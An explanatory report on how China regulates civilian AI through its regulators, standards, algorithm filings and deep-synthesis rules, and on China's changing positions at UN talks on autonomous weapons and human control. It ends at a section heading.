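# China's AI safety testing, supervision and standards, and its position on human control of military AI

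## Who makes China's AI rules, and by what instruments

China regulates artificial intelligence through laws, ministry rules and technical standards that have grown quickly in number since 2021, but it has no single AI law. Companies that offer AI services to the Chinese public follow rules for particular kinds of system, such as recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. Many of these companies must test their product and register it with the internet regulator. In arms-control talks, Chinese diplomats say that weapons with autonomous functions must stay under human control. Different institutions make civilian and military AI policy, and no published rule links the two.

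In much of China's civilian AI policy, controlling the technology conflicts with using it for economic growth. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, describes a cycle since 2017 in which the emphasis shifts between control and growth as China's view of its technological standing and economic position changes.

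### The civilian institutions

The Communist Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, and its Central Committee set priorities in speeches and planning documents, and officials turn these into rules. Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) found no sign that Xi directs AI regulation in detail. State media do not credit him with doing so, although they do in other fields, and the regulations lack the uncompromising line that usually marks his interventions. In 2018 he said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but left others to decide how. The Central Committee was more specific in December 2020, when it listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the matters that needed rules by 2025.

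The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans and regulations. Its 2017 AI plan set the goal of world leadership by 2030. The State Council would submit any draft national AI law to the National People's Congress, the legislature.

Most of the actual rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator founded in 2014. *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) calls it "one organization with two nameplates" because it is both a Party office and a government agency. It co-issued MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* under its Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Its original job was to control online content, which largely explains why China's first AI rules dealt with news feeds and fake videos. The CAC also runs the two procedures that matter most to companies,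 filing and security assessment. In a filing, a provider submits details of its algorithm or service and receives a public number. In a security assessment, it documents a set of tests and checks, which the regulator may repeat.

Other ministries hold pieces of the field, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, sets out:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and helps to write standards and ethics rules.
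- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy. It led on AI principles in the early years but did not sign the first binding rules on algorithms.
- The Ministry of Public Security pursues AI-enabled fraud, deepfake offences and other cybercrime.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) handles competition and consumer protection.

Research institutes under the ministries also do some of the work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, under MIIT, has worked closely with the CAC on AI projects. MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported that the academy was preparing a centre to carry out ethics reviews for companies.

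The technical detail comes from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which now has a working group on AI safety. TC260 is formally a standards body and the CAC is the regulator, but in practice they work closely together. TC260 prepared the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2026, under CAC guidance, and the drafters it assembled included the CAC's own data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The work involved 26 institutes, universities and companies, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews.

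### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose. On its title page, TC260's official bilingual *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) translates the word as "safety" in the document's title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. One guide by the law firm HSF Kramer lists the 2024 version as both a "Safety" and a "Security" framework.

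The choice matters because English-speaking specialists tend to use "AI safety" for accidents and for systems that escape control, and "security" for attacks and threats to the state. A Chinese *anquan* assessment can cover all of these, as well as politically forbidden content. Framework 3.0 has a principle on preventing loss of control, and OhmyNews points out that its list of risks also includes supply chains cut by foreign export controls and threats to ideological security. The word "safety" in an English title is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese document covers.

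### What binds, and what happens on a breach

Under China's Legislation Law, laws rank above State Council regulations, which rank above ministry measures. A separate Standardization Law governs standards. The table lists the instruments from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Issuer | Example | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law; Personal Information Protection Law | Fines, suspension of business, loss of licences. The personal information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |
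| State Council regulation | State Council | Regulation on Network Data Security Management | Fines and suspension under the regulation itself |
| Ministry measures | CAC, often with other ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service, modest fines. Heavier penalties need a law or State Council regulation behind them |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardization Administration | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-generated content | Providers may not offer a product or service that fails it. Penalties come from related laws |
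| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration | Basic security requirements for generative AI services | No penalty of its own |
| Technical document | TC260 | Emergency response guide for generative AI services | No penalty of its own |
| Framework | TC260, under CAC guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework | None |

Ministries can write measures quickly, but they cannot attach large penalties to them. The 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms, for example, cap their own fines at 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large platform. The CAC's stronger powers come from the general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Legal 500 describes it as a statutory basis for later rules, since it contains no detailed duties.

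Ministries also publish "opinions" and similar policy papers, which the table leaves out. Officials act on them, though a company cannot ordinarily be fined for breaching one alone. The Supreme People's Court likewise issued opinions on AI disputes in September 2026. They are neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, as Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) explains, but they guide every court that hears such a case.

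The number of standards, which are at the lower end of the table, is growing. According to HSF Kramer, SAMR announced in September 2025 that China had issued 30 national AI standards and was accelerating the development of 84 more. Most are probably recommended standards, which are nominally optional.

The filing procedure shows how a recommended standard gains force in practice. The 2023 measures require, in general terms, that a company opening a chatbot to the public use lawful training data and prevent unlawful output. The company must also file and attach a security assessment, and it cannot properly launch until the filing succeeds. An official has to decide whether the assessment is good enough. The measures set no pass mark, but the recommended standard contains test methods and thresholds, so the official has a ready reason to send back an assessment that falls short of it. According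 to Legal 500, recommended standards are not enforceable, but regulators widely refer to them when judging compliance with rules that are.

Courts may give companies a second reason to comply with recommended standards. Under the Supreme People's Court's opinions, liability still usually depends on fault, and judges consider what preventive measures a company took. Greenberg Traurig advises that documented safeguards will strengthen a defence. A record of compliance with a recommended standard seems an obvious way to document safeguards, but the opinions are too new for any court decisions to have confirmed this.

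### How a rule forms

Sheehan's two Carnegie papers give the fullest public account of how these rules come about. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A new product, a scandal or an economic change creates a problem. Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities shape how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies then argue over remedies, and finally the ministries write the text. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers. For example, Sheehan treats the Central Committee's 2020 call for rules on algorithms and deepfakes as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the regulator for both subjects, rather than as the order from the top it appears to be.

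The drafting itself went roughly as follows for the first two sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media:

1. One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus takes the lead. It consults outside experts, sometimes over a hundred for one regulation, and may ask a few of them to draft clauses.
2. The bureau circulates its text to the rest of the CAC, and then to other ministries.
3. The CAC publishes a draft for public comment.
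4. It revises the draft and sends it round the ministries again.
5. It issues the final text, often with other ministries as co-signatories.

The CAC makes concessions to agencies that co-sign its rules, and in return gets their support and enforcement staff. It issued the 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms alone. SAMR, which enforces competition law, co-signed the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Sheehan infers that SAMR asked for the clause.

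Public comment can also change a text. Sheehan called the final generative AI rules of 2023 "significantly less restrictive" than the draft. State Council procedure sets thirty days as the norm for comment on ministry measures, but the period can be shorter for policy papers. Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026) reported that the National Data Administration opened its draft opinions on data for AI to comment from 26 November to 6 December 2026.

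Much of this process is hidden from outsiders. Regulations do not name the bureau that drafted them, so observers guess it from the office that collects the comments. Expert groups do not always publish their membership. The bargaining between ministries leaves no public record except the differences between the draft and final text. Sheehan worked backwards from those differences, the first appearance of key terms in state media, and conversations with advisers who took part. This method is better at showing where an idea came from than why officials adopted it, and on several points he says he does not know.

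The model also rests on rules about online content, the CAC's main field. In 2023 Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved into industry and research. So far it has kept its central role but shares it more with other agencies. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a policy that the CAC issued jointly with MIIT and the state economic planner in May 2026. The policy covers AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

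### The military institutions

The Central Military Commission, rather than any of these bodies, decides how the armed forces use AI. Xi chairs the commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and, like the CAC, is both a Party and a state body. It makes the regulations that apply inside the armed forces and publishes few of them. The Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to the commission's rules, and the Data Security Law does the same for military data. The CAC's generative AI measures apply only to services for the public.

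The Ministry of National Defence has less power than its name suggests. It deals with foreign militaries and the press but does not command troops.

China states its position on autonomous weapons mainly through the foreign ministry. The ministry's arms control department prepares the papers and statements that Chinese delegates bring to UN talks on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The ministry also comments on civilian AI. In September 2026, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and for the UN to take the main role in governing it, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He was answering questions about AI in general, not about weapons specifically.

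A foreign ministry paper is good evidence of China's negotiating position but much weaker evidence of the orders under which the PLA deploys and uses its weapons, because the ministry does not write those orders.

### Three degrees of human involvement

"Human control" of a weapon can mean different things. Military writers usually distinguish three arrangements by the human's position relative to the "loop" of finding, selecting and attacking a target.

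With a human *in* the loop, the machine may find and propose a target, but it does not fire until a person approves that particular attack. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects and attacks targets on its own while a person watches and can stop it. Some guns that defend ships against incoming missiles can work this way. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody approves or supervises the attack once the weapon is active. An example is a drone launched into an area to strike whatever radar it detects there, with no further contact with its operator.

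A weapon that needs a person's approval does not fire if the operator hesitates or the radio link fails, while a supervised weapon goes ahead in both cases unless its designers made it stop when it loses contact. Supervision also requires enough time to intervene, and a person with two seconds to judge an attack may have little practical ability to stop it. Approval can become meaningless too, if an operator accepts every target the machine proposes. A government that endorses "human control" without more detail could mean either arrangement.

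China's civilian AI documents use similar language. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* notes that the country's basic ethics documents call for human-in-the-loop control. According to The Standard, the May 2026 policy on agents says that users should keep the final decision and that developers must improve their ability to intervene in and block improper behaviour. Those duties apply to companies and their customers, but the PLA takes its rules from the Central Military Commission.

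## 2017 to 2022: the first algorithm rules and the algorithm registry

### The 2017 plan and the ethics principles

The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 was mainly a programme for research and industry, but it also set dates for regulation. According to *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), a full translation published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, China was to have ethical norms and regulations "in some areas" by 2020. It was to have a first body of AI law and be able to assess and control the security of AI systems by 2025, and to have a more complete legal system by 2030.

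The plan's passage on supervision was broad and vague, naming no regulator and containing no duty that a company could breach. Officials were to hold designers accountable and supervise how people used the technology, so that oversight ran from an algorithm's design to its results. They were to develop test methods, a shared testing platform and security certification. They were also to watch AI's effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan called for quick study of safety legislation for two fields, autonomous driving and service robots.

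In June 2019 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight governance principles, which included fairness, privacy and a requirement that AI be safe and controllable. In September 2021 the committee published a longer code of ethics, which, like the principles, carries no penalties. The code allows people to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction or halt a system at any time, and it requires that AI always remain under human control.

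*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation that codes official documents from several jurisdictions, found that China's use of binding legislative approaches rose 50% between 2017 and 2024, the largest increase among the jurisdictions compared. This count is rough, and it measures the direction of policy better than its force. It also doesn't explain why China's first major AI regulations dealt with news feeds and face-swapping rather than cars and robots.

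### A news app without an editor

The rules on recommendation algorithms go back to a dispute over Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), an app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao chose stories for each user by predicting what they wanted to read, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app was a neutral platform. He said it should not be used to teach users values and did not need an editor-in-chief.

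The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, responded within weeks with an editorial on 23 December, which argued that editors-in-chief were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In September 2017 its website published three articles on consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms over vulgar content, the "information cocoon" that hides other viewpoints from readers, and copyright. The last article called on the government to improve its regulations.

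Officials punished ByteDance, which owns the news app Toutiao, before they had any rules on algorithms. The Beijing branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Toutiao's managers in December 2017, and two days later the app replaced its default social news feed with one that promoted the Party's account of events. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. A separate regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration, permanently banned ByteDance's joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public.

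Sheehan argues that concern over who selected the news drove this campaign. Since 1949 the Party had been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let software make that decision. State media rarely used the term "algorithmic recommendation" until criticism of such apps grew in late 2016, which supports his argument. He also grants that there were ordinary reasons for complaint, including deceptive medical advertisements. An employee of another app told him that whenever the number of monthly users began to fall, the team put more sexual content into users' feeds.

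### Face-swapping

Synthetic media became a public issue in February 2019, when an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip spread widely, and its maker removed it within two days and apologised. In April legislators added a ban on using technology to fabricate a person's likeness to the draft civil code. In August the app Zao let anyone make face-swap videos, and within days it topped Apple's Chinese download chart.

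The CAC responded with two sets of rules at the end of 2019. In November, it and two other agencies prohibited the use of deep learning to make fake news and required conspicuous labels on fabricated audio and video. In December, it ordered platforms to use their recommendation systems to promote "positive" information and to respect users' right to choose, which it did not define. Sheehan regards the November rules as a hurried response to Zao.

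Meanwhile the CAC had asked an industry alliance, led in practice by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, to study both subjects. The alliance's committee drafted a pledge and technical requirements for recommendation systems, and asked companies for examples of software that made or detected deepfakes. Companies took part in the discussion well before the Central Committee called for rules in December 2020.

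The CAC could extend its existing content rules and sanctions to both technologies, but it had no similar basis for regulating cars or robots. This difference probably explains the order in which China regulated these technologies better than any ranking by danger does.

### Delivery riders and the first draft

The text came to cover other concerns as it was drafted. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food-delivery riders. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of the market, and their algorithms set each rider's route, deadline and pay. The article, which drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese labour sociologists, described riders who ran red lights to meet those deadlines, and some who died. After a public outcry, Ele.me let customers agree to wait five more minutes and Meituan added eight minutes of flexibility. Many commentators dismissed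 these changes as cosmetic.

In July 2021 seven agencies, led by SAMR and the CAC, told delivery platforms to set deadlines with a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm". The CAC then addressed the issue in its rules on recommendation algorithms. Advisers who worked on the text told Sheehan that it did so because of the *Renwu* article. The state was less tolerant of riders organising themselves, and police often detained strike leaders.

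That summer, users of the social network Weibo also alleged that people could pay to have unwelcome topics removed from its "hot search" list of trending subjects. Weibo denied this on 23 August 2021, according to Pandaily's *China's Top Internet Regulator*. Four days later the CAC published its draft, which prohibited the manipulation of trending lists. The timing makes the scandal useful background, but the CAC must have written most of the draft beforehand.

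The public had until 26 September to comment, as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) notes. Regulators signed the final version on 31 December. The main changes appear in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation of the final text:

- Besides SAMR, whose arrival brought the ban on monopolistic practices, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security joined the CAC as signatories.
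- A new article prohibited algorithmically generated fake news and required a permit for online news services.
- Another new article told providers to consider the needs of elderly users and protect them from fraud.
- The drafters removed a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels by which a platform sorts its users.
- The range of fines rose from 5,000–30,000 yuan, the figure for the draft in IAPP's *CAC unveils draft regulations on 'algorithmic recommendations'*, to 10,000–100,000 yuan.

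The article on workers was probably already in the August draft, since DigiChina does not count it among the changes. Sheehan says in one place that the draft contained it, but in another lists it among the additions to the final text.

### The duties of March 2022

The provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. They cover five kinds of algorithm: those that generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches, or dispatch work and make similar decisions. They do not use the phrase "artificial intelligence".

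The rules' content duties reflect the dispute with Toutiao. Providers must spread "positive energy" and stop the transmission of unlawful material. They must also set up manual intervention so that front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows show information in line with "mainstream value orientations", but they may not control trending lists to influence public opinion or escape supervision.

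Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations, delete the tags a platform has attached to them, and demand an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. Companies may not charge customers unreasonably different prices on the basis of their habits, steer minors towards addiction, or use dispatch algorithms that deny workers their pay and rest. *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, a Chinese commentary that the Washington think tank CSIS has translated, welcomed the opt-out as a global precedent and discussed the difficulties of putting the rules into practice.

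The fines apply to only some duties, such as providing the off switch and filing the algorithm. Regulators must use other laws to deal with breaches of the articles on workers, prices, minors and monopolies, so a delivery company that overworks its riders faces no fine under the provisions themselves.

Some companies still changed their products. An engineering manager at one delivery platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that revising the dispatch algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan did not establish whether riders' conditions improved, but the anecdotes he heard suggested the work remained gruelling.

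### From "deepfakes" to "deep synthesis"

The Central Committee had asked for rules on deepfakes, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 covered "deep synthesis", a term that no state media outlet had used before May 2020. In a report published that month, the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat and a large games and video business, called "deepfake" an unscientific label for all AI-generated media. The institute proposed "deep synthesis" instead, described uses in entertainment, education and health care, and warned governments against hasty regulation.

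The CAC adopted the term and defined it broadly to cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. It is unclear whether Tencent lobbied for the wording or the term had simply entered common use. The result was mixed for Tencent, since a rule limited to face-swapping would have affected far fewer of its products. Sheehan also considers it possible that regulators had planned a broad rule anyway.

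The CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security signed the final text in November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023. By Sheehan's summary, a company that offers synthesis tools must:

- review users' prompts and the resulting output, by software or by hand;
- keep fake news off its service;
- remind users to obtain a person's consent before they edit that person's face or other biometric features;
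- carry out a security assessment, or hire someone to do it, if its tools edit such features or produce content that might involve national security or the nation's image;
- put a digital watermark in everything it generates, and add a conspicuous label where the content might mislead the public.

Firms that supply the underlying technology to such services must also assess its security and file their algorithms, even if they have no contact with the public.

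### How a company files an algorithm

Chinese authorities have long kept registers of websites, books, building projects and much else under the name *beian* (备案), or filing. The earliest public call for an algorithm registry that Sheehan found came in 2016, after a student died following bogus treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. The legal scholar Liu Deliang argued that without a register nobody could tell whether Baidu altered search results for money. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms used by its own agencies. The Chinese registry covered companies' algorithms instead and excluded the government's.

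An ordinary filing under the 2022 provisions proceeds as follows:

1. The company decides whether its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". The provisions leave these terms undefined. In practice the duty covers all AI services open to the public, according to Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*. Even an app that recommended parenting tips appeared among the first filings.
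2. Within ten working days of starting the service, the company opens a filing in the CAC's online system. It uploads its business licence and names an individual who is responsible for the algorithm, with proof of that person's employment.
3. It describes the algorithm, lists the data sets used in training with their sources, and states whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. It attaches a security self-assessment on one of seven templates. The template for personalised recommendation covers the diversity of content, for instance, while the one for dispatch covers the evaluation of decisions.
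4. It explains where in the product users encounter the algorithm, how many people use it each month and what protections it has for young users. It also drafts the summary that the public will see.
5. The regulator has thirty working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it grants the filing, issues a number and publishes the summary. If they are incomplete, it refuses and gives the reason.
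6. The company displays the number in its app or on its website. It must report changes within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty if it ends the service.

The CAC published the first thirty entries in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined the one for Weibo's hot search list. Like most others it was a single page with six short answers, and it explained the ranking in roughly these terms:

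*score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient*

The formula shows that three kinds of activity push a topic up the list, but not how Weibo measures them, over what period, or how it sets the coefficient. The formula also has no term for the manual intervention that the provisions require. Sheehan and Du remark that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could almost have guessed the formula. A user could not use such a description to settle the August 2021 argument about paying to remove topics.

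The filing number shows that a company submitted a complete set of papers and that the regulator accepted them, not that the description is accurate or the algorithm safe. Regulators can cancel the number if the company lied. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers described ordinary algorithm filing as relatively easy and largely a formality, in contrast to the separate filing for large generative models, where officials test the product before it opens to the public.

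### The Chinese and British registers

Pi and colleagues compared China's registry with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard on aims, legal basis, coverage, information required and publication. They read the laws, guidance, templates and official explanations for each, then counted and classified the public entries.

| | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Whose algorithms | Companies' public-facing services | Central government departments and some other public bodies |
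| Start | 2022, compulsory | 2021, voluntary; compulsory for central government from February 2024 |
| Entries | 5,822 by November 2025 | About 80 in 2025 |
| Official review | Procedural check, with testing for large generative models | None |
| Consequence of not registering | Fines, removal from app stores, a block on launch | No formal consequence |
| Public access | Short summaries in downloadable Word files | Detailed records in a searchable database |

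The British records are far more informative, but nobody outside the department responsible verifies them. For example, two police forces published a record in 2022 for a tool that grades the risk of domestic abuse, and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the record still had no assessment, and it could be learned only from other sources that the forces had put the tool on hold.

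In China, the filings were more useful taken together than any single entry was. The 5,822 filings came from 3,787 organisations, 76% of which had filed only once. Tencent filed the most, with 33. About 87% of the filings were for generative AI, although the authorities had built the registry for recommendation algorithms. DeepSeek had appeared in a batch of filings seven months before its language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

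The number of registry entries is an imperfect measure of how many distinct systems are in use. A company can file the same model twice, once as a service to the public and once as technology for business clients, as Bit Wise shows with Baidu's ERNIE. Shenzhen has also offered up to one million yuan per registered algorithm, which gives firms a reason to file more of them.

The 2022 provisions let companies file ordinary algorithms after launch. Pi and colleagues describe the Chinese system as "pre-market approval", which fits the filing of large generative models but describes the rules for ordinary algorithms poorly. In practice, those rules now work somewhat more like approval, because some app stores require a filing number before they list an app.

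### What the regulator learns

The argument that the registry gives regulators insight depends on the unpublished part of each filing. Sheehan and Du reconstructed some of this part from screenshots in the CAC's user manual, which show questions about data sets and personal information and the upload page for the self-assessment. The public entry omits the answers and the self-assessment, so officials hold more than Weibo's bare formula. The provisions also require companies to keep network records and to give technical help during inspections. The CAC can use the filings to decide whom to question and roughly what to ask about.

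However, each company writes nearly all of its own filing. Sheehan and Du found no sign that filing gives the state access to source code or to the algorithm itself. Meituan's entry states that its software calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Officials could check this only with the company's data or their own tests, and they may also lack the expertise. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, ByteDance staff resorted to metaphors at one meeting with the CAC because the officials understood so little of the technical detail. Even an honest developer often cannot explain why a deep-learning system produced a particular recommendation.

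Pi and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not observe how regulators verify submissions, and they set out to compare the registers' designs rather than their effectiveness. Neither they nor Sheehan and Du cite a case in which officials discovered a false description by comparing a filing with the working algorithm. The objection therefore holds for ordinary algorithms. The registry gives the state a good list of who operates them, but a much less reliable account of how they behave.

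Sheehan and Du expected the registry to be useful mainly as a base for further demands. They wrote that before it existed, officials "didn't know what they didn't know". The CAC has used it this way. It added a separate procedure for technology suppliers after the deep-synthesis rules, and then a far more demanding one for generative AI.

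## 2016 to 2022: how China defined the autonomous weapons it would ban

China set out its position on autonomous weapons in papers and statements under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Members extend the treaty to a new weapon by negotiating a protocol. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. They began discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2014 and created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on them in 2016.

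In 2016, China doubted that any autonomous weapon could comply with the laws of war. By 2022, it was proposing to ban only those that have five particular traits at once.

### The 2016 paper

In December 2016 China submitted a short paper, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), to the treaty's Fifth Review Conference. China wrote that LAWS had no agreed definition, that most states denied such systems existed, and that states had to agree on a definition before discussing anything else. The paper lists no defining traits itself, but says states would have to settle how to measure levels of autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and what part a human plays. China wanted strict wording on the human role and rejected "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners favour, as too vague.

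China was less cautious about whether the weapons could be lawful. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and prohibits attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. China doubted that LAWS could make the distinction and said outright that they could not make decisions about proportionality. It added that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the weapons' actions. China also argued that national reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems because they vary from state to state and are not binding.

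The paper also warned that LAWS would make wars cheaper and more frequent, although it described them as well suited to missions amid nuclear, biological or chemical threats. It supported a binding protocol on their use, like the treaty's protocol on blinding lasers.

China still argued from IHL at the GGE's meeting in November 2017. Its delegates said that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot meet the law's requirements, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. That criterion would ban a drone that could not tell soldiers from civilians, even if its operator could switch it off at any moment.

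### 2018: five traits and a ban on use

China set out the five traits in its paper for the April 2018 GGE meeting: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. Kania quoted all five from that paper within days of the meeting, in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). Some later accounts cite only the 2022 paper for them, including Gerald Mako's article for the Lieber Institute, *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

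In 2018 China defined LAWS by the traits. A weapon that lacked them fell outside the subject of the talks, even if it was highly autonomous.

In the 2018 paper, China also did not repeat its 2016 support for a binding protocol. As Kania notes, it asked only for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply, and warned against prejudging the outcome in ways that might impede AI. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wished to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

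The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, added China to its list of countries that wanted a ban, which then numbered 26, but marked the entry with an asterisk. Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of the meeting, explains that the delegation told the campaign, when asked, that China would ban use but not development or production. She describes China's wish for a protocol banning use as new. The word "ban" was new, but China had already backed a binding protocol on use in 2016.

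At the same meeting, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected any negotiation of new law. China therefore went further than the other large military powers in supporting new law, but it proposed that the law cover very little.

Other governments had not agreed on a definition either. The GGE's chair, Amandeep Singh Gill of India, sorted their proposals into four approaches, which Wareham summarises:

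- discard every characteristic that has no bearing on the treaty's purposes;
- put all proposed characteristics on a master list, then judge each one by technical, legal and political criteria;
- ask which functions and decisions people hand over to the machine, and leave levels of autonomy aside;
- start from the consequences that states want or want to avoid.

China's list mixes these approaches. It includes evolution, which is a technical property of the software, and indiscriminate killing, which is a consequence of using the weapon.

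### The eleven guiding principles of 2019

In November 2019 the treaty's members, including China, endorsed eleven guiding principles. The principles are not binding and do not define LAWS. In summary:

1. IHL applies in full to all weapons systems, including any LAWS.
2. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
3. Interaction between humans and machines can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and should ensure that its use is lawful. How much is needed depends on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.
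4. Weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command and control.
5. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
6. States that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risk that terrorists obtain them.
7. Risk assessment and mitigation belong in design, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider whether the technology can help them to comply with IHL.
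9. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
10. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
11. The CCW is an appropriate forum, because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

The wording on responsibility came from the GGE's 2018 session. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called it an "important line in the sand", according to Scoop's *Autonomous weapons that kill must be banned, insists UN* (2019). But it does not specify how much control a person must have. None of the principles requires a human to approve each attack, and under the third, the amount of human involvement depends on the circumstances. China's next two papers follow that third principle closely.

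### The 2021 paper on military AI

In December 2021 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented a paper to the treaty's Sixth Review Conference. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported that he described it as China's first proposal for regulating military AI. He also said great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare, China tells UN weapons review*.

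The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers military AI in general and contains neither the five traits nor a call for a ban. Its main sentence on control states that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that countries must make efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. It does not specify which systems are relevant. A state could also make the required effort and still field a weapon that it cannot stop.

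The other demands are similarly general. Countries should:

- treat humans as finally responsible, and train operators;
- build in "necessary human-machine interaction" across a weapon's life, in light of the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics;
- regulate in tiers, according to risk;
- avoid the premature use of technologies that could have serious consequences.

### The 2022 paper: unacceptable and acceptable weapons

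China used the five traits again in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The UN issued the paper on 9 August, although the translation by China (2022) is dated July. The traits had defined LAWS as a whole in 2018, but now they described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. China proposed that states prohibit these weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones, while talks on the definition of LAWS could continue separately.

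An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control. China takes this to mean that people can use the weapon in a secure, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the international humanitarian law principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each country would choose its own measures and how to carry them out. The paper provides for exchanges of experience between states but no outside inspection.

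China justified the division with the "killing chain", the sequence of observation, orientation, decision and action that leads to an attack. It argued that autonomy at some links need not cause indiscriminate harm, so a general prohibition could undermine legitimate defence. It gave reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy outside the chain, which is hard to reconcile with its own list, since the first link is observation. The example also leaves unclear how the paper would treat software that finds targets for a separate weapon.

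In November 2022 China followed this with a paper on the ethical governance of AI, which Xinhua (2022) reported.

### What each trait means

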